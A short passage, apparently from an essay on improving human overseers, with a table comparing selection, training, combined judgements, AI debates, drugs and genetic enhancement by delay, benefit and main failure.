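Employers can combine these measures, as the trained tournament teams did, and could use them with enhanced overseers too. Separately, they compare with enhancement as follows:

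| Measure | Delay | Property improved | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing by results | Weeks or months of trial work | Accuracy; impartiality and honesty if employers screen for them | No track record for rare, high-stakes decisions |
| Training | Less than a day | Accuracy; resistance to persuasion | May cause people to reject sound arguments too |
| Combining judgements | Almost none | Accuracy; honesty if members can't collude | Shared errors and shared bias |
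| AI debates and critiques | Almost none | Accuracy, mainly when people can check the objections | Automation bias, loss of skill and circular trust |
| Drugs or brain stimulation | Almost none | Perhaps accuracy, slightly | Gains may not carry over to complex work |
| Strong genetic enhancement | Probably until the 2050s or later | Probably accuracy; the rest uncertain | Arrives too late without a long halt |
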